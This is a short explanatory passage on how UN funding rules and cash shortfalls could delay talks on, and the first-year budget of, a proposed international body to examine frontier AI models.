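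A lack of money could delay both the talks and anything states create. Before the Assembly votes on a resolution with new costs, the UN's staff must estimate them and a committee of financial experts must review the estimate. The UN is already short of cash, and a moderator at the July event called the unpaid contributions unprecedented, particularly those of the United States. Meeting rooms and interpreters for a few months of talks are fairly cheap, but hiring people who can examine a frontier model is expensive. The Assembly normally settles each year's budget in late December, so if states created an overseer in November 2027, they would have about a month to find money for its first year.
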